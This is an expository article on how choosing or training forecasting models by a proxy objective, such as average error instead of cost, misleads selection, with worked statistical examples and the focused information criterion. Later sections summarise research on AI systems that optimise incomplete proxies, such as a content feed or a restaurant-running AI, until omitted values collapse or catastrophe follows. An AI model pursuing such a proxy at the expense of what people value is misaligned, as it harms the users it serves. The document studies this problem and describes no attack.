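# Proxy-objective misspecification in machine learning model selection and forecasting

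## What it means to choose a model by a proxy objective

Proxy-objective misspecification is a mismatch between the measure developers use to train or choose a machine learning model and what they want from the model. Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that scores how wrong each prediction is. Developers usually train several candidates and keep the one that scores best on data not used in training, a step called model selection. The outcome they care about, such as profit or a timely flood warning, is often hard to measure, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A model can do well on the proxy and still serve its users badly. It can also improve the outputs that the proxy emphasises and leave others unchanged or worse.

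### A shop that picks its forecasts by average error

A shop orders bread each evening for the next day. Each unsold loaf costs it 1 dollar, and each missing loaf costs it 5 in lost sales and annoyed customers. Over the same four days, model A's forecasts missed demand by −2, −2, +2 and −2 loaves, and model B's by +3, +3, −1 and +3, where a minus sign means the forecast was too low. A is off by 2 loaves on average and B by 2.5, so a manager who chooses by average error picks A. But if the shop orders exactly what the model forecasts, A's errors cost 32 dollars over the four days and B's cost 14. Average error gives equal weight to a missing loaf and an unsold one, although a missing loaf costs this shop five times as much.

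Real sales data show a milder version of the same thing. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared seven forecasting models on one food department in Walmart's Californian stores. They charged each model's orders by the formula

$$C = h\max(Q-D,0) + b\max(D-Q,0),$$

where $Q$ is the order, $D$ is demand, $h$ is the cost of a unit left over and $b$ is the cost of a unit short. They set $h=1$ and tried three values of $b$. The two best models were both neural networks: an LSTM, which reads the sales history day by day and carries a memory forward, and a temporal CNN, which passes filters over a long stretch of history at once.

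| | LSTM | Temporal CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.243 | 1.293 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.207 | 2.260 |
| Daily cost, $b=2$ | 1.858 | 1.888 |
| Daily cost, $b=5$ | 3.704 | 3.674 |
| Daily cost, $b=10$ | 6.781 | 6.652 |

The LSTM is more accurate on both error measures, but the temporal CNN is cheaper when a shortage costs five times as much as a leftover. The costs in the table imply that, on an average day, the LSTM ordered about 0.63 units too many and 0.62 too few, while the temporal CNN ordered about 0.70 too many and 0.60 too few. The CNN's total error is larger, but more of it comes from leftovers, which cost less than shortages. The two models break even when a shortage costs about 3.5 times as much as a leftover.

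I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, which is under 1% at $b=5$ and about 2% at $b=10$, on 28 days of test data. Average error also worked reasonably well across the whole field, ranking the simple baselines well behind the neural networks, but it was less reliable between models with similar errors. ARIMA had slightly lower errors than Holt-Winters smoothing, another classical statistical method, but led to higher costs. The same kind of mistake between the two best models matters more because it changes which model is selected.

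Both models have a more basic problem, which is that neither is trained to predict the cheapest order. Ordering one more unit costs $h$ if the unit stays on the shelf and saves $b$ if a customer wants it, so the cheapest order is the level that demand stays below with probability $b/(b+h)$. At $b=5$, demand should stay below the order on five days in six. Minimising absolute error instead gives an estimate of the median, which demand exceeds half the time, and minimising squared error gives an estimate of the mean. Under either model the shop met only about 63% of demand. Adding a safety margin to the orders, without retraining either model, might well have saved more than the choice between the two networks.

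The gap was larger in a simulation of truck spare parts. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) generated three years of artificial demand under 48 scenarios and tuned every model's settings to minimise mean absolute error. It then ran the forecasts through an inventory simulator that counted the costs of storage, rush orders and poor service, among other things. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small decision trees, had an error of 0.43 and a total cost of 820,000. Croston's method, a 1972 formula that separately forecasts the size of orders and the time between them, had a higher error, 0.52, but the lowest cost, 740,000. A random forest had the same error as XGBoost but a total cost of 750,000, so two models with the same selection score differed in cost by 70,000. The paper gives no measure of spread for the costs, and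 a different ordering policy might change their ranking.

Average error is sometimes a reasonable guide. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, ran simulations on a broader set of retail data and found that accuracy matters more when holding stock costs at least about as much as losing a sale. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best choice.

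### The vocabulary

The bread shop is enough to illustrate most of the terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A number that scores how wrong a prediction is; training lowers its average | Squared error: a forecast of 8 loaves against demand of 10 has a loss of 4 |
| Metric | Any number by which people judge a model, whether or not training uses it | The share of demand that the shop met |
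| Validation data | Data that developers keep out of the fitting and use to compare candidates | October's sales, for models that learned from January to September |
| Model selection | Choosing among candidate models, settings or training checkpoints by a score on data outside the fitting | Keeping the model with the lowest average error in October |
| Design objective | The loss or metric by which developers actually train or select a model | October's average error |
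| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters | Average error, in place of money lost |
| Weighted loss | A sum of losses over outputs, cases or classes in which some count for more than others | Counting each missing loaf five times and each unsold loaf once |
| Targeted and untargeted outputs | The quantities that the design objective emphasises, and those that it omits or gives little weight | Saturday forecasts, if Saturdays count triple; weekday forecasts |
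| Proper scoring rule | A score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities | The squared gap between the stated chance of selling out and what happened (1 or 0) |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | The shop sells out on about 30 of the 100 days that had a forecast chance of 30% |

A weighted loss can combine different kinds of quantities. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) defines total cost as the sum of excess stock, lost sales and fluctuations in orders, each weighted by a unit cost that the business sets.

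A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the true probability. Suppose the true chance of selling out tomorrow is 70%. A forecaster who states 70% has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, where lower is better, while one who states 100% has 0.30. Absolute error reverses the ranking, with 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Selecting models by absolute error therefore tends to favor overconfident ones. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that states the shop's yearly average every day is calibrated over the year but doesn't help decide how much to order tomorrow.

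### Three places where an objective enters

Developers choose an objective at three points, often without noticing that the choices are separate. They choose a training loss to fit the model's parameters, a selection criterion to pick one of the candidate models, and a metric to report to users. The reported metric may not measure what users care about.

In scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, these are separate settings. A user fits a model with one loss, tunes its settings using the metric given in the "scoring" parameter, and can compute any other metric afterwards. If the user leaves "scoring" blank, the search uses the model's default criterion, which is one way to choose a model by a proxy by accident. The library's guide, *Metrics and scoring*, recommends deciding first which quantity to predict, then using one matching score for both training and evaluation. Its example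 is a network provider that promises no interruption longer than a minute on 99% of days. The provider needs to predict the 99% quantile of each day's longest interruption, so it should use the loss that fits that quantile to train the model, tune its settings and compare alternatives.

Fixing one of the three does not fix the others. If the bread shop trains with a fivefold penalty on shortages and then picks a checkpoint by average error, it can lose part of what it gained in training. In Fukuhara and colleagues' setup, the mismatch was at selection, because they tuned by absolute error and judged by cost.

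Using one score throughout is a good default, but with finite data, training on a different score sometimes gives better results. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, trained models to predict how large another model's error would be on a given case. Some predicted the squared error directly. Others predicted a logistic version of the error, which flattens out for very large errors, and their predictions were then converted back into squared errors. Across ten regression datasets, with XGBoost as the predictor, the logistic approach had eight more wins than losses when the goal was to rank cases by squared error, and three more when it was to rank them by absolute error. This is probably because squaring lets a few extreme errors dominate training. Another training target, a squared error that keeps its plus or minus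 sign, lost on nearly every dataset. Whether a different training loss helps therefore has to be tested on the goal itself.

### The wrong objective and the wrong model

Objective misspecification is different from model misspecification, which occurs when no model in the family being considered matches the process that produced the data. Either can occur without the other.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a case in which the wrong objective ranks a perfect model below an uninformed forecast. The task is to forecast a volatile asset price each day. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean, while a "pessimist" knows nothing and forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician), but the statistician has a much lower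 mean squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist). The statistician does worse on absolute error because she reports the mean, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error and is less than half the mean in this skewed distribution. A forecaster who has the same knowledge and learns in advance that absolute error will be used reports the median and gets 0.86.

For the opposite case, suppose the shop sells twice as much bread on Saturdays but uses a model that can only produce the same forecast for every day of the week. No choice of loss will make that forecast right for both Saturdays and weekdays. It will fall somewhere between the two, depending on how the loss weights them, and making it more accurate for one makes it less accurate for the other. If the model can forecast Saturdays separately, it no longer has to trade one off against the other, and with enough data it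 will learn the right number for each day however heavily the shop weights Saturdays.

The better a model family fits the world, the less it matters how developers weight the cases, but the weighting stops mattering entirely only under strict conditions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers all the losses that are consistent for a given quantity, meaning that the quantity's true value minimises their expected value. These losses are sure to agree on which of two forecasts is better only if both forecasts are correctly specified and one uses all the information behind the other. Competing models seldom meet either condition in practice, so two analysts can each choose a defensible loss and select different models.

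### What can happen when the objective changes

Suppose developers change the objective to improve one output, the target. The target may or may not improve, and any other output may improve, stay the same or get worse. That makes six possible results, and each has a plausible cause.

| | Other output improves | Other output stays the same | Other output worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target improves** | Both depend on a pattern that the old objective neglected | The model has room to fit both, or the two share nothing | The two compete for the same limited model |
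| **Target does not improve** | The new weights happen to help cases that nobody had in mind | The model already fitted the target as well as the data allow | A few heavily weighted cases dominate, and the model fits their noise |

"Improves" has to mean that the quantity that matters gets better on fresh data. A fall in the new training loss is not evidence of this, because training is designed to lower that loss.

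Changing the model can also affect several outputs at once. In the Walmart data at $b=5$, a shop that switches from the LSTM to the temporal CNN lowers its cost, which was the target. The share of demand it meets also rises, from 62.0% to 63.2%, but both error measures get worse. An average over the untargeted outputs would obscure these opposing changes, so each output needs to be reported separately.

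### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money as a guide for controlling inflation. Of the several ways to measure that quantity, each country tended to choose the one that had so far had the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, suggested that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog,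 he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

The version most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin from the year before.

Both wordings bring to mind people who game the measure, such as a teacher who drills pupils for the test. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model this kind of behavior, with people manipulating the inputs to a prediction model once it is in use. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, two of which can occur even if nobody reacts to the measure. In the "regressional" kind, picking the candidate with the highest score also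 favors candidates whose scores were raised by chance errors. In the "extremal" kind, strong selection picks unusual cases where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Their machine learning example is a simple curve that fits well over the observed range but is wrong beyond it.

Even the central banks' trouble may have been partly of the first kind. A relationship chosen because it was the steadiest of several in the past will probably look less steady afterwards, even if no bank or borrower changes its behaviour.

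A proxy can differ from the true objective even when nothing responds to the forecast or the score. In Fukuhara and colleagues' simulation, truck parts failed at random, regardless of either. XGBoost beat Croston's method on the measure that guided the tuning, but it cost more.

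## Why improving one output can cost another

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, $t$, and uses it as the prediction for two outputs. The correct value is 0 for the first output and 1 for the second. The developers train the model on the weighted loss

$$L(t) = w\,t^2 + (1-w)(t-1)^2,$$

where $w$ is the share of the weight that goes to the first output. The slope of this loss is $2t - 2(1-w)$, so the loss is lowest at $t = 1-w$. With equal weights, $t$ is 0.5 and each output has a squared error of 0.25. If the developers then decide that the first output matters more and raise $w$ to 0.9, $t$ falls to 0.1. The first error drops from 0.25 to 0.01, and the second rises from 0.25 to 0.81.

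The new loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the plain sum of the two errors rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The trade-off gets worse as $w$ increases further. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the first error by less than 0.01 but increases the second by 0.17.

### Outputs that the loss leaves out

The model may also use $t$ to predict outputs that the loss does not include. The errors on those outputs then depend on whatever value of $t$ training happens to produce.

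| Ideal value of the output | Error at $w=0.5$ ($t=0.5$) | Error at $w=0.9$ ($t=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |

If an output's ideal value is $a$, its error changes by $(0.1-a)^2-(0.5-a)^2 = 0.8a-0.24$. Outputs with an ideal value below 0.3 therefore improve, although nobody targeted them, and those with an ideal value above 0.3 get worse.

At 0.3 the error is the same before and after, but the prediction has gone from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low. In the bread shop, where shortages cost more than leftovers, that change would be expensive, and squared error would not show it. Although the error is unchanged, the weights do affect this output, since its error would be zero at $w=0.7$.

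### Giving each output its own parameter

Giving each output its own parameter removes the conflict, just as separate forecasts for Saturdays and weekdays do. The loss becomes $w\,t_1^2 + (1-w)(t_2-1)^2$. For any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, it is lowest at $t_1=0$ and $t_2=1$, where both errors are zero.

The weights matter again if something keeps training from reaching that minimum. Developers often add L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of $0.1(t_1^2+t_2^2)$, $t_1$ stays at 0, but $t_2$ is 0.83 with equal weights and 0.5 at $w=0.9$. The second error rises from 0.03 to 0.25 with no improvement in the first, which was already zero.

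Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose both parameters start at 0.5 and every training step moves each one downhill by 0.1 times the slope of the loss. After 20 steps the second error is 0.004 with equal weights and 0.11 at $w=0.9$. After 200 steps it is below 0.0001 in both cases.

Neural networks show much the same pattern. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained classifiers that gave some examples more weight than others. The weights influenced the networks early in training, but their effect faded with further passes through the data if the network was flexible enough to separate the classes in its training set. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase mathematically.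 *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which loss weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

The statistical version of the result is older. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Shimodaira showed in 2000 that weights can have no effect when the model family contains the true process, and that unweighted fitting is then the best choice given enough data. The paper also notes that the neural network findings all came from losses with exponential tails, such as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Weights may well keep their influence under other losses.

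Using separate parameters for each output can increase error. If the two outputs had the same ideal value and the developers had one noisy measurement of each, a shared parameter would average the measurements and have half the expected squared error of separate parameters. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) derives a general form of this trade-off for models that learn several tasks at once. Splitting the tasks into groups, each with its own shared features, helps when the reduction in interference exceeds the loss of information that the tasks could have shared. Tasks with little in common need more capacity or their own paths through the model.

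### The Pareto front

A model is on the Pareto front if no other candidate does better on one measure without doing worse on another. In the one-parameter example, the front consists of every $t$ from 0 to 1. Moving along it always improves one output and worsens the other.

A model that is not yet on the front can improve on every output at once. Suppose training stopped too soon and left $t$ at 1.2, with errors of 1.44 and 0.04. Completing the training with $w=0.1$ gives $t=0.9$ and errors of 0.81 and 0.01. Both outputs improve, even though the new weights favour the second. When developers change the weights and every output gets better, the most likely explanation is that the old model was not yet on the front. More training with the old weights might also have improved every output.

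The front also depends on which candidates and measures the developers consider. If they allow two parameters, it shrinks to a single point where both errors are zero. If they instead add a third output with an ideal value of 1.2, the model at $t=1.2$ joins the front, because any change to $t$ would increase that output's error.

Minimising a weighted loss with a positive weight on every output always selects a point on the front, but it can miss other points on the front whatever the weights. For example, three candidates with errors of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) are all on the front. If the weights sum to 1, the middle candidate always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while the better of the other two never has more than 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. Developers who want that model need a different selection rule, such as a cap on the error of each output.

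### Losses that target the same quantity can still disagree

A model that forecasts only one quantity may face the same kind of compromise between cases. Every loss that is consistent for the mean is a Bregman loss, with the form

$$L(y,\hat y) = \phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\phi'(\hat y)(y-\hat y),$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $\hat y$ is the forecast and $\phi$ is any strictly convex function, meaning one that curves upward throughout. Setting $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives squared error. Other choices put more weight on errors at high forecasts, or at low ones.

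These differences affect what a model learns when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) fits a straight line to an outcome that equals $X^2$ on average, where $X$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. Patton's formulas give the line $0.75+X$ for a loss that emphasises low forecasts, $2X$ for squared error and $-3+4X$ for a loss that emphasises high forecasts.

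| $X$ | True mean | Emphasis on low forecasts | Squared error | Emphasis on high forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −2 | −7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.75 | 6 | 9 |

The third line matches the true curve at $X=3$ but is far from it at $X=-1$. A model that included $X^2$ would fit the true curve under all three losses, just as separate parameters removed the conflict between the two outputs.

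Patton proves a related result for model selection. If one forecast beats another on squared error, it will also win under every other Bregman loss, provided that the two conditions already mentioned hold (correct models, and one forecaster who knows everything the other knows) and neither model contains estimation error. Similar results hold for quantile forecasts, and for forecasts of whole distributions under proper scoring rules.

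Breaking any one of the conditions can reverse the ranking. To show this for wrong models, Patton compares two crude forecasts of a series in which each value depends on the previous five. One forecast repeats the latest value and the other averages the latest two. Repeating the latest value does better under squared error and similar losses, but averaging does better under losses that weight high or low forecasts more strongly.

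The same series shows the effect of estimation error. When forecasters have only 36 observations to estimate their models from, the correct five-lag model beats a two-lag model on squared error. Under more lopsided losses, the two-lag model does better because it has fewer parameters to estimate, and its bias adds less to the loss than the five-lag model's variance does.

For the information condition, Patton imagines two forecasters who see different signals. One sees a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other knows whether a crisis is coming. Crises happen 5% of the time and lower the outcome by 5. The forecasters' mean squared errors are close, at 2.19 and 2.00 respectively. The crisis forecaster does better under losses that emphasise low forecasts, while the other does better under losses that put enough weight on high ones.

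The ranking of real forecasts can also depend on the loss used. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation between 1982 and 2016. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff came first, followed by the median professional forecaster and then the median consumer in a University of Michigan survey. Under losses that put enough weight on high forecasts, the consumers ranked above the professionals. None of the differences was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about who forecasts inflation better. Some rankings also stayed the same. When Patton compared two individual professionals, one did worse under every loss tried. Patton advises telling forecasters the exact loss in advance, because a request for "the mean" leaves too much unspecified.

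### What happens to the attributes that a proxy omits

In the one-parameter example, an output outside the loss may improve or worsen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which everything the proxy omits falls to its minimum. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and the user values all of them. The proxy includes only $J<L$ of them and increases strictly with each one it includes. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits the possible states $s$. $C$ also increases with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on a common resource.

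An optimiser raises the proxy as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute ended above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without affecting the proxy. The optimiser could then spend that resource on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

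Their example is a content feed whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and the designers maximise a proxy, revenue plus engagement quality. Revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.07 each. If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, they end at zero, and the total falls to 14.1. The total may first rise as high as 20, so designers who check only the early results could conclude that the proxy works.

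#### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument holds only if the attributes share a resource. If revenue and well-being had separate budgets, lowering well-being would free no resources for raising revenue, so it would not improve the optimiser's objective.

The theorem also needs a proxy that can always rise further. With a target such as "at least 50 units of revenue", sacrificing other outputs gains nothing once revenue reaches 50. Prediction error has a similar limit, because it can't go below zero. In the one-parameter example, setting $w=1$ removes the second output from the loss and gives $t=0$. The second output's error is then 1, which is bad but far from the worst possible, since a prediction of 10 would have an error of 81. If the omitted output's ideal value were 0, its error would be 0. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to forecasting models in general. It fits better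 where each gain on the target uses up something that the other outputs need, as when a small network has too little capacity for all its tasks.

Because the theorem assumes convergence, it describes only the end of the process. Designers can't use it to predict how soon the omitted attributes will start to fall, or whether an optimiser that stops halfway will do any harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a different model, in which an AI system pursues a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system tends to produce catastrophic results, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

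Even when all the assumptions hold, the final state may be better than the starting point. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two non-negative attributes, $x$ and $y$. True value is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$, and the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Maximising the proxy leads to $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is $(3,3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is $(2,2)$, even though $y$ drops to its minimum in both cases.

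Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy pushes true utility below any given level. Neth objects that the result depends heavily on this second condition, since real attributes may have a floor that prevents the worst outcomes. The theorem's requirements also exclude any utility function with a worst possible value, though proxies can plainly fail under those functions too.

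Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance". Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that full optimisation always leaves things worse than they were. The start at $(3,3)$ meets this condition and the start at $(2,2)$ does not. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can still use it to ask whether any gain on the proxy would make up for losing this attribute entirely.

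One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. They also consider changing the proxy over time so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the moment. Neth replies that both remedies may require measuring the attributes that designers left out because they could not measure them.

### Proxies that include everything

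Adding the missing attributes to the proxy does not fully solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute that people value but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. Assuming the set of possible attribute values is bounded, they prove that some tradeoff proxy is sure to bring true value down to a level $\eta$ or below, in the limit of full optimisation, if and only if some point on the Pareto front has a true value of $\eta$ or less.

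For example, suppose true value is $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative and $a^2+b^2\le 1$. The highest possible true value is about 2.24. Maximising the proxy $a+2b$, which includes both attributes but swaps their weights, gives a true value of about 1.79. The worst point on the front is $a=0$, $b=1$, where true value is 1, and by the theorem some tradeoff proxy leads there. No tradeoff proxy can lead to $a=b=0$, where true value is 0, because that point is not on the front.

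Cross and colleagues illustrate the result with an AI system that runs a restaurant, where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. A proxy can increase with both and still reach its maximum when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

A weighted loss that covers every output has the same weakness. In the one-parameter example, any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1 puts the model on the front, but at $w=0.99$ the second output has an error of 0.98. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. Estimating how often training would produce one requires a probability distribution over proxies, which their model does not include.

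## Choosing a statistical model for a stated quantity

An analyst can avoid trading outputs against each other at the wrong rate by choosing a separate model for each output. In 2003 the statisticians Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort proposed the focused information criterion (FIC) for this purpose. The analyst first names the quantity to estimate, such as one patient's chance of surviving five years, then estimates each candidate model's error on that quantity and selects the model with the smallest estimated error.

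The usual measure is the mean squared error, which for a model $M$ is

$$\mathrm{mse}_M = b_M^2 + \sigma_M^2.$$

The bias $b_M$ is the model's average error over many imagined repetitions of the study. The variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures how much its estimates vary between repetitions. A model with few terms usually has more bias and less variance than a model with many.

### How FIC estimates the error

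The analyst doesn't know the true value, so she can't compute the bias directly. She starts from a "wide" model, which contains every term under consideration and which she assumes to be adequate. The gap between a candidate's estimate and the wide model's estimate serves as an estimated bias, $\hat b_M$. Part of that gap is sampling noise, so its square tends to overstate the squared bias. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, a review of the method, therefore subtract the variance of the gap, $\hat\tau_M^2$, and replace any negative result with zero:

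$$\mathrm{FIC}_M = \max(\hat b_M^2 - \hat\tau_M^2,\ 0) + \hat\sigma_M^2.$$

Suppose the wide model gives an estimate of 13 with a variance of 6, a narrow model gives 10 with a variance of 2, and the gap between the two estimates has a variance of 4. The narrow model scores $(9-4)+2=7$ and the wide model scores 6, so the analyst uses the wide model because it has the lower score. If the narrow model had given 11, it would have scored $(4-4)+2=2$, and the analyst would have used it instead. The choice switches when the estimates are about 2.8 apart.

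An analyst who knew the true bias would use the narrow model whenever that bias was below 2, even if the model was wrong. FIC is meant to get the same benefit from data, but it sometimes fails. Even when the narrow model has no bias, noise pushes the gap past 2.8 about 16% of the time.

### The contrast with the Akaike criterion

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), from the 1970s, is a more common way to choose between statistical models. It is

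$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data, $k$ is the number of parameters, and lower is better. This is a score for overall fit with a charge for complexity. Nothing in the formula depends on what the analyst wants to estimate, so AIC leads to the same model for every question.

If two models differ by a single parameter, FIC and AIC select the same one in large samples, whatever the stated quantity. With two or more extra parameters, they can disagree. Suppose a wide model adds a slope for age and a slope for weight, with uncorrelated estimates that lie 2 and 0.5 standard errors from zero, and the only alternative is a model with neither slope. AIC selects the wide model because the squares of those two numbers add up to 4.25, which is above its threshold of 4. If only one of the slopes affects the stated quantity, FIC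 compares the square for that slope with 2. It therefore selects the wide model if the quantity depends on age alone, since $2^2 = 4$, and the narrow model if it depends on weight alone, since $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

Claeskens and Hjort compare AIC and FIC on 691 people with type 1 diabetes, using 32 models of the risk of serious damage to the retina. AIC selects a model that includes pulse rate and urine protein. FIC selects the same model for men with a high body-mass index and pulse rate who have protein in their urine. For similar men without protein in their urine, FIC replaces pulse rate and urine protein with a measure of blood sugar if they have swelling in the retina, and with body-mass index if they don't.

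### Several quantities at once

Often an analyst wants one model for a range of similar tasks. Claeskens and Hjort (2005), in *Minimising Average Risk in Regression Models*, conceded that FIC often "demands too much focus of its user" and developed a weighted version, which they now call the average FIC, or AFIC. The loss for model $M$ is

$$L_M = \sum_{j} v_j\,(\hat\mu_{M,j}-\mu_j)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value of quantity $j$, $\hat\mu_{M,j}$ is the model's estimate of it, and $v_j$ is a weight that the user sets. AFIC estimates the expected value of this loss, again from squared bias and variance.

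In an invented example with two quantities, A and B, the mean squared errors are as follows.

| | Narrow model (squared bias + variance) | Wide model (squared bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity A | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Quantity B | 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |

With accurate estimates of these errors, FIC selects the narrow model for A and the wide model for B. An analyst who needs a single model has to set weights, $v$ for A and $1-v$ for B. The weighted error is then $0.18-0.15v$ for the narrow model and $0.10-0.05v$ for the wide one, so any weight on A above 0.8 selects the narrow model. Compared with the wide model, this lowers A's error by 40% and raises B's by 80%. At $v=0.9$ the weighted errors are 0.045 for the narrow model and 0.055 for the wide one, a modest difference that hides the large increase in B's error.

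Both models are on the Pareto front here, but with four times as many observations, only the wide model would remain on it. The variances would fall to a quarter and the biases would stay the same. The narrow model's error on A would be 0.015, against 0.0125 for the wide model. The wide model would then be better on both quantities, so no choice of weights would select the narrow model.

The weights also have to account for units. If B is a probability, writing it as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies its squared error by 10,000. An analyst who then leaves the weights equal is in effect choosing the model on B alone.

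In linear regression with large samples, AFIC agrees with AIC when it gives equal weight to the predicted mean of every observed case. Someone who uses AIC has therefore accepted a set of weights, probably without realizing it. Sometimes this does little harm. For the 25 people in the diabetes study who had swelling in the retina but no urine protein, the best model by AFIC had an estimated error of 0.0858, compared with 0.0859 for the best model by AIC.

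### Bird species in the Andes

The differences are larger in an example from ecology. *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (Claeskens, Cunen and Hjort, 2019, reposted in 2026) analyses counts of bird species on 14 "vegetation islands", isolated patches of high-altitude vegetation in the Andes. The data include each island's area, elevation, distance from Ecuador and distance from the nearest other island. The paper compares 113 regression models, from one with no variables to one with all four and their six pairwise interactions.

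The first question was how many species to expect on Chiles, the island nearest Ecuador, where the observed count was 36. The table gives each model's estimate and the square root of its FIC score, which estimates the model's error in number of species. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is similar to AIC but usually penalizes each parameter more.

| Model | Variables | Estimate for Chiles | Estimated error | AIC |
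|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by FIC | Distance from Ecuador | 38.9 | 4.38 | 112.7 |
| Best by AIC | All four, three interactions | 39.8 | 5.30 | 91.4 |
| Best by BIC | All four, one interaction | 33.7 | 5.14 | 91.9 |
| Wide | All four, six interactions | 38.3 | 6.05 | 95.7 |
| Narrowest | None | 20.7 | 19.17 | 143.3 |

The model selected by FIC fits the 14 islands as a whole much worse than the one selected by AIC, by 21 points of AIC. For Chiles, though, its estimated mean squared error is about a third lower.

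They also asked how likely an island is to have more than 30 species, weighting all 14 islands equally. AFIC selected a model with area, elevation, distance from the nearest island and one interaction. This model leaves out distance from Ecuador, the only variable in the model for Chiles. AIC and BIC selected the same models as before.

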